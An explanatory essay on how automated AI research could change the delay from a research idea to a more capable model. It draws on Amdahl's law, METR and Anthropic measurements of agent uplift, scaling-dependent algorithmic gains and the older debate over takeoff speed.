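# How automating AI research would change the time from an idea to a more capable model

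## The path from a research idea to a more capable model

AI research is the search for ways to make artificial intelligence models more capable or cheaper to train. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ("frontier") models. They improve each generation partly by using more computing power ("compute") and partly by using better methods and data. An *insight* here means a new method or finding that could make models better or cheaper to train. Before an insight can improve a model, researchers have to test it, fit it into the plans for the next model and train that model, which usually takes months.

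AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, now do part of this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that agents write and run code at AI companies, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Automated AI research* goes further, with agents doing the work of researchers and engineers, from proposing ideas to running the experiments and reading the results. That could shorten the months between an insight and a better model, and it could also change how smoothly AI improves. The size of both effects depends on which steps take up the time between the insight and the model.

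### One idea's route

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company thinks of a better way to filter the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. The researcher suspects that the current filter throws out useful documents.

In the first test, which takes little compute, an engineer trains two small models that differ only in the filter and compares their errors on text that neither has seen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work roughly between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets.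 Developing the filter will take both kinds of work at nearly every stage.

A good result on small models may not hold on larger ones, so the team repeats the comparison at ten times the size, then at a hundred times, and draws a curve through the results to estimate what the filter would do at full size. Many ideas fail at this stage. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anson Ho quotes him in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. Small tests can also miss ideas that work in larger models. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, yet both matter a great deal in larger models.

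These trials use *experiment compute*, which is computing power for testing ideas. It excludes the computing power the company uses to train the final model, serve customers or run AI systems that do research. The trials that use the most compute are *near-frontier experiments*, whose size is a fixed, sizeable fraction of the largest current training run. Each of these experiments therefore needs more compute as the largest run grows.

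If the filter passes its tests, the team has to get it into a planned training run. The company has reserved chips for a set period and fixes the training recipe on a certain date, so a filter that is ready a week later has to wait for the next run. The filter must also work alongside the changes other teams want to include, and two improvements that each help alone may help less together.

The next step is post-training, the further stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems. An idea about post-training can be applied to a model that already exists, so its route is shorter than the filter's. The company then tests the model and releases it. Toner and colleagues report that the company's researchers often start using new models for their work before the public can. When research relies on the company's own models, the date they become available internally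 matters more than the public release date.

Rivals are the last to benefit from a finding. They read what the company publishes, hire its people or train their own models on its model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Diffusion* is the spread of a finding from the people or agents who made it to others who use it, and it can be quick. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute, which Epoch AI finds less mysterious if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These gaps are only a rough guide to how quickly rivals copy findings, since a rival can reach the same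 score with methods it developed itself.

### What an insight is worth

Researchers compare insights by their *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the company trains a model with 100 units of compute using the new filter, and would have needed 300 units to reach the same ability with the old filter, the new filter's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

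*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

The company has paid for 100 units of compute but would need 300 to get the same result with the old recipe, so its effective compute is 300 units. If a second insight doubles efficiency without reducing the filter's benefit, effective compute rises to 600 units.

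The factor of 3 may not hold at every size. A *scale-dependent improvement* is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. As an example, Epoch AI cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Researchers who tested only at the smaller size would have greatly underestimated its gain at the larger one.

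The same unit can measure how fast the whole field progresses. Ho's best guess is that better software, meaning both algorithms and data, cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. These ranges are so wide that the tenfold figure is useful only for rough calculations. Ho also suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress that people credit to algorithms, which is why the filter is a fair example of an insight.

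### Why large insights have come in gradually

People who expect AI to keep improving gradually point to three delays along this route.

Slow diffusion helps smooth the field's progress. A technique that one team has shown to work may take a while to reach other teams in the same company, and longer to reach other companies, so the field as a whole benefits over many months. Slow diffusion doesn't smooth the progress of the company that had the idea, though, and may just leave it further ahead.

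Scale-up tests also run at human pace. Each larger test waits for the one before it, and between runs people read the results, argue about what they mean, look for bugs and write the next version, mostly in working hours. The method improves during this time. Its first version is often worse than the polished method it will eventually replace, and a company has little reason to adopt it until it is at least slightly better, which makes a large jump in capability at the switch less likely.

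Companies commit their compute months ahead. They can't abandon a half-finished training run for every new finding, so they save each one for the next run and add it along with many others, most of them small.

Together, these delays imply that even a large insight improves models in stages. Suppose an insight yields a thirtyfold gain once it is mature. The company gets a threefold gain from a crude version in one model, another threefold from a refined version in the next, and the rest from a third model, eighteen months after the start. Thirtyfold over eighteen months is roughly tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess at the ordinary pace. So an insight of that size could account for all software progress over those eighteen months without raising the pace above normal.

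Reasoning models fit the pattern of delays smoothing out progress fairly well. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 but did not release o1 until September 2024, and later models improved on it step by step. One case isn't enough to establish that the delays made progress gradual, since the method may simply have needed time to become good. Committing compute in advance can also make progress less even. A company that trains a large model once or twice a year accumulates finished improvements and releases them together, so progress that was gradual to the staff looks sudden to the public.

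### Would automated researchers share the delays?

The argument describes organisations staffed by people, who sleep, unintentionally keep findings within their own team, and need days to work out why a run failed. Copies of an AI agent could read every experiment log in the company within an hour, start each test as soon as the last one ends, and examine a hundred failed runs at once. If these human delays account for most of the months between an insight and a model, automating the work might also remove the smoothing.

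Part of the wait doesn't depend on who does the research. A training run that takes three months on a given set of chips takes that long whether a person or an agent designed it, and a near-frontier experiment uses the same amount of compute either way. Agents might need fewer such experiments, though. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that careful science could, in principle, predict a large gain at full size even where small tests show little or no gain. Economists use a production function for research, a formula that relates inputs to discoveries, to model how far thinking can substitute for experiment compute.

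### A shorter delay, a faster trend and a capability jump

Shorter delays, a faster trend and sudden jumps often get lumped together, and it's easy to have one without the others.

Suppose a company's researchers produce insights at a steady rate, and automation cuts the time each insight takes to reach a model from nine months to three. The company's models will then stay six months ahead of where they would have been, but they will improve no faster than before because the researchers still produce insights at the same rate. The transition can mislead an observer because, if the delay shrinks over half a year, the models of that half-year incorporate a full year's insights, and progress appears to double before returning to its earlier rate.

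Faster improvement in models requires more insights per month, or better ones. Shorter delays can lead to more insights per month when each idea depends on the results of the one before, because a company that completes a cycle in three months instead of nine fits three times as many cycles into the same period.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the company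 has already met the threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the assessment's main finding was that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. However that evidence is interpreted, a doubled pace means faster progress rather than a sudden jump in capabilities.

A *capability jump* is a gain in what the best models can do that is large compared with the gain the existing trend would have brought in the same time. The faster the trend, the larger a gain must be to count as a jump. If the trend were tenfold a year and the thirtyfold insight went from idea to finished model in one month, it would deliver nearly eighteen months of ordinary software progress in that month, which is clearly a jump. But if automated research had already raised the trend to tenfold a month, the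 same insight would be worth about six weeks of progress, and few people would notice it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses a *software intelligence explosion*, a runaway loop in which AI keeps improving AI methods on a fixed stock of chips. This would be an extreme case of a faster trend, and it need not contain a single jump.

### The older dispute

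The argument over sudden and gradual progress is older than large language models. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise because an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make more, and because small differences between minds can have enormous effects, as they did between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson expected many separate advances and thought AI would begin as uploaded human brains, an idea that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls less likely now that machine learning has advanced faster than brain uploading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for gradual progress in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, which reworked some of Hanson's arguments and added others. Before incredibly powerful AI, Christiano wrote in a passage reproduced in *Will AI undergo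 discontinuous progress*, "we will have AI which is merely very powerful", and the gap between the two would probably last years. He also held that a slower takeoff means faster progress, since the weaker systems would transform the economy first. Commenting on the post in 2021, Yudkowsky found this framing disingenuous because gradualists usually expect the large effects to come at a later date. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts a takeoff as continuous even if the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is short, provided capabilities rise without sudden jumps.

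### Assistance and replacement

How much time AI saves also depends heavily on whether it helps researchers or replaces them. One machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. This is still assistance, because the researcher chooses the task and decides what the answer means. If agents write an experiment's code in minutes but the results then wait a week for someone to look at them, faster coding doesn't shorten that wait. If AI replaced the researcher, the results wouldn't have to wait for a person.

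Toner and colleagues found that experts at a workshop disagreed about how automating AI research might affect progress. In two of the scenarios they described, AI takes over a growing share of the work until humans do none of it, and progress then either explodes or fizzles out. In a third, speeding up some parts of the research helps less and less because the parts that stay slow limit the overall pace, a pattern known in computer science as Amdahl's law. In a fourth, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central even when research moves very fast. The participants could not agree on what evidence would show in advance which scenario was right, because what one saw as a bottleneck, another saw as a source of future growth.

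People still do part of this work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives an early answer of no, based on an Epoch AI evaluation called InnovationEval. According to AISI, the remaining human work is mostly choosing what to study and judging the results.

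## Estimating how much of the delay is human working time

Automation can only shorten the time a project spends waiting for people. In the filter example, people write the code for each test, find out why a run crashed, read the results and decide what to try next. The rest of the time, chips are training a model or the finished filter is waiting for the next scheduled run. To separate the two, an estimator can check, for each day on the project's calendar, whether the next step was waiting for a person or a machine. Timesheets are a poor substitute because they include work that doesn't hold up the project. If an engineer tidies up code during a three-week run, having an agent do the tidying would not make the project any faster.

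### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that gets faster and s is the factor by which it does.

Suppose the filter takes ten months to reach a finished model, of which six are spent waiting for people and four waiting for machines and schedules. If agents do all the human work ten times as fast, the human share p is 0.6, the speed-up of that share s is 10, and the overall speed-up is about 2.2, so the ten months become 4.6. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't bring the total below the four months spent waiting for machines and schedules.

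If agents speed up only the coding, debugging and monitoring, which took four of the six months, and people still spend two months reading results and choosing what to do next, then p is 0.4 and the path takes 6.4 months. Making the agents a hundred times as fast as people, instead of ten, would save about eleven more days. Having them also read the results and choose what to do next would save nearly two months. The estimate therefore depends much more on which work agents can take over than on how fast they do it.

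### What agents change

Agents have changed coding the most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Debugging has sped up too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

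Agents can also watch runs day and night. Someone who works 40 of the week's 168 hours leaves the project unattended for the other 128. An agent that worked at the same speed without stopping would finish a person's week of work in under two days. Working continuously helps most with short experiments, whose results might otherwise sit overnight before anyone looked at them. It helps much less with a run that takes three weeks, unless the run crashes outside working hours.

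Running many copies of an AI saves time when the work can be split up. For example, if a bug has twenty possible causes, twenty copies can each check one. But when each step in an argument depends on the last, only faster thinking will finish it sooner.

### How much of the work agents can do

Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out an experiment and choosing which one is worth running. Claude does very well at carrying out experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

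Claude also did well on a more open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that was closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments and shared findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

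Anthropic acknowledges that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals. It has tried to measure a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful route, and it asked models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic selected moments where the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the rise between the two models is more informative.

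Outside evaluators see a similar divide. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

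Models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

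A longer time horizon shortens the delay because the project waits for people less often. An agent that can work reliably for only half an hour needs a person to check it many times a day, and some of those checks will wait until morning.

Still, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark may not be able to take over 27 hours of a researcher's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire with little context two hours, though an experienced colleague might do it faster. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that, at an 80%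 success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's in-house figures. Some of that gap may arise because researchers delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, and harder tasks as the agents improve. Even so, using a benchmark horizon without adjustment would make an estimate of the delay unreliable.

### Can agents improve what experts have already improved?

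Much of the work at a frontier company is making small improvements to methods that experts have already refined, which may be harder than speeding up new code. In July 2026, METR tested agents on this kind of work using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error rate as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

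METR measured each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. People would achieve more than the agent with a larger budget and less with a smaller one.

To estimate how much human work the progress took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each contribution from its code and discussion. METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1%. This figure is probably too low because it leaves out much of the reading and thinking that led to the ideas. One contributor had spent around 500 hours in a year just thinking and talking about the contest.

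The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on experiments and on running the model itself. METR then retested their solutions, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. In the retests, the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Speed-ups of this size are equivalent to one or two human contributions.

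The maintainer of the speedrun would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. Its best idea, rewriting how the program loads data, came from timing each training step.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their chips inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would reduce the cost of runs but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up much. The newest models in the study are also several months old, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

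The speedrun also shows how p changes along the path. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Human working time is almost all of the delay when a full training run takes two minutes, but almost none of it for the final training run of a frontier model. The filter project's early stages are close to the speedrun and its late stages are close to that final run, so agents should shorten the early stages far more.

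### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It is also unclear how much of this work is research.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon paper, addressed this in a METR note in July 2026. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they now code eight times as fast and carry on doing exactly the same work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.8. But researchers change what they do when code becomes cheap. They might build a tool that wasn't worth a week of their time, or run an analysis they would have skipped. Kwa allows for this with a common economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

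research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, a researcher's total output grows by a factor of M^β, called *researcher uplift*. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, researcher uplift is about 2.8.

The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. At the extreme, if every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their code, because even if code took no time to write, they would only have twice as much time for other work. They produced eight times as much code, so Kwa concludes that extra code can partly substitute for other work.

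The conclusion depends on the new code being as valuable as the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the true increase is 4.4 times and researcher uplift falls to roughly 2. People also write code they barely need, such as a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate of uplift, allowing for these doubts, is about 2.5, and other METR staff disagree with it.

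Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from another figure. Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood, an AI safety research group, points out that this could mean several things:

| Meaning of "4x" | What it would be equivalent to |
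|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | All staff do everything four times as fast, without AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | The company has four times as many staff of the same kind, without AI |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI |

The third is the easiest to reach, because people took on many of last week's tasks only because they required little effort with AI, but the first is worth far more. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the first was about 1.55.

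AI progress also depends on compute, so none of these numbers is its overall speed-up. Redwood's rough formula for progress in methods is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and it attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to methods and the rest to larger training runs. With compute unchanged, a fourfold serial acceleration would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, Kwa's 2.5 would make it about 1.4 times as fast, and Redwood's 1.55 about 1.2 times. Redwood is unsure of the exponents and thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are somewhat plausible for labour. Either value would change these results considerably.

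Amdahl's law is the better guide to the delay in a single project. The filter needs a certain series of tests, and writing extra code for other projects doesn't get the filter's results any sooner.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times the progress

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, a company can't double the gain by running it twice. METR compares this to apple-picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them clean quickly, leaving nothing there for a second copy. People work more slowly but can reach higher.

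Trammell (2026) generalizes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds no discoveries if it only makes the same ones as the first. Extra researchers, human or AI, therefore help only if they can work on different tasks at the same time and combine the results. Trammell thinks standard economic models of automated research are implausible in assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. For example, a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

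In Trammell's model, useful research effort is either the amount of research labour and other resources available or the amount that current "parallelization technology", such as tools for coordinating teams of agents, can put to use, whichever is smaller. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, it never holds progress back. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology being researched, AI progress can still explode, though later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Which case applies is an open empirical question. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to see when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

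There are good reasons to expect agents to work together better than people do. New copies need no training, and they can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

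Copies would be most useful in the early stages of the filter, when many versions need testing. They would do little to speed up steps that depend on earlier ones. The team could save time by running its small, medium and large tests all at once, but this would use more experiment compute, because the team would start the large test before learning from the small one whether the idea was any good.

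### Will human judgement remain the limit?

In the ten-month example, the path takes 6.4 months if people keep the two months of judgement and 4.6 if agents take them over. Lambert (2026), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects in *Lossy self-improvement* that people will keep most of this work. He accepts that agents will get good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and the best researchers have the harder job of making many ideas work together without damaging what the model could already do. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. Adding agents and compute also brings more repetition, so he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

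Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great flashes of insight. It says researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, Anthropic argues, each person can direct much more work than before. This is a fair answer about how much research a company gets done, but a weaker one about the delay. A project that needs a person's decision still waits for that person, who now has more projects to decide on.

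A stronger reply is that judgement may be the next skill models learn. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test of next steps is some evidence for this, though choosing the next step in a debugging session is very different from deciding what a company should work on for a year. METR could not get a single useful evaluation out of the models it tested in November 2026, which supports Lambert's view, at least for now.

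The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He and Arvind Narayanan have argued that frictions in real workplaces stop benchmark results from turning directly into productivity. AI companies probably have less of this friction than most employers, because they build their own tools and can change their procedures to suit them. Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic grew from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen months. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service, so it can't yet replace human reviewers.

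For late 2026, it seems reasonable to assume that agents speed up coding, debugging and monitoring several times over, but not the choice of goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. The company says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

### What misleads an estimator

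People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but even Anthropic thinks its employees' real gain in March 2026 was somewhat below the fourfold increase they reported.

Estimates of time saved are especially unreliable for tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so it is wrong to count the four years as time saved in developing a better model.

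Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also warn that self-reports may be too optimistic. They stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But forecasts can also be too sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR later put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate.

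The best remedy would be to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, but METR found that such a trial is impractical because developers now like using AI too much. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot couldn't measure how much faster they were than people with no AI.

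## Judging whether small experiments can replace large ones

Agents can't make a three-week training run finish sooner, but a team that could skip the run would save all three weeks. The filter's developers test ideas at increasing sizes so they can drop most bad ones before spending much on them. If they could predict the large result from the small ones, they could skip a stage and shorten the four months of waiting that faster coding doesn't reduce.

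### How a result can change with size

The filter might work only for small models. A small model needs little text, so the team can train it on only the best documents, while a much larger model may need more text than a strict filter lets through. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites work in which filtering helped at small amounts of compute but did worse as compute grew, until it was best not to filter.

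Careless tuning can also make a gain shrink. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. When they picked settings at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best result in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. If the team tunes the new recipe more carefully than the old one in a small test, it may credit the filter with a gain that came from the tuning and will fade in larger models.

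Some efficiency gains grow with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new method needs only C/f(C) units of compute to match the old method with C units. For a scale-independent improvement, f(C) is constant. A method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations still doubles it at 10^25, so one test at any size is enough to measure the gain. For a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) grows with C, and researchers need tests at several sizes to measure how fast it grows.

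Small differences in slope add up to large gains. *Loss* is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Suppose that the loss above some unavoidable minimum falls as a/C^α with the old method and as b/C^β with the new one. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If α is 0.09 and β is 0.12, the gain grows as C^0.25, so a method that doubles efficiency at 10^18 operations improves it 200-fold at 10^26. If β is instead 0.115, the gain at 10^26 is only about 110-fold, so a small difference in the measured slope nearly halves the estimated gain.

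### Evidence from the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The best placement of normalisation, a step that keeps a network's internal numbers in a manageable range, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

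Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching away from the older LSTM design, implies that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. At this size it was only 7.9 times as efficient. A single old component may fit badly into an otherwise modern model, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was. A company that combines the results of separate small tests would overestimate the total gain in the same way.

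A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the slopes. They have since revised the paper, and the changes give some idea of how firm the numbers are:

| Efficiency gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, easy loss target | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer over LSTM, harder loss target | 26 | 29 |
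| Transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| All changes together, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The components that researchers added to the transformer after 2017 gave about the same gain at every model size. In the revised paper, two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency by 2023: the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

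Much of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore have come from running the same few ideas on more chips. Using the first version's figures, Forethought puts the total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold for companies whose compute kept growing. For someone who stayed at 10^18 operations throughout, the gain was 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute. Most of the fixed-compute gain came from the transformer.

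Later work on mixture-of-experts models, which split a network into many parts and use only a few for each piece of text, suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues treated this design as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute, although they disagree about its size. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other estimated a twentyfold gain at 10^20.

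The main weakness of the transformer result is that it extrapolates so far. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The slopes could change in between, and the revision has already halved the total for 2023. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. I expect the direction of the finding to hold in larger experiments, but the exact factors to change.

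### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported a similar pattern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Josephson's team tested several methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, whereas published estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale run from 10 to 50 times. Josephson drew the strong conclusion that the largest advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

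A gain that grows with the size of a run can still be visible in a small one. The largest advances that Josephson discusses are the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, and researchers first developed all three in runs of roughly 10^19 operations or fewer. One modern chip can do a run of that size in about an hour, and a frontier run of 10^26 operations is ten million times larger. The researchers only needed to learn from a small test that the idea was worth pursuing, not how large the gain would eventually become.

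Multi-query attention is an especially weak example of an idea that needs large experiments. Josephson's team found that it gave no gain in training, but it is meant to reduce the memory a model uses while generating text. Engineers can calculate that saving without running an experiment. If 32 parts of a model share one set of stored values instead of keeping one each, the values take up a thirty-second of the space.

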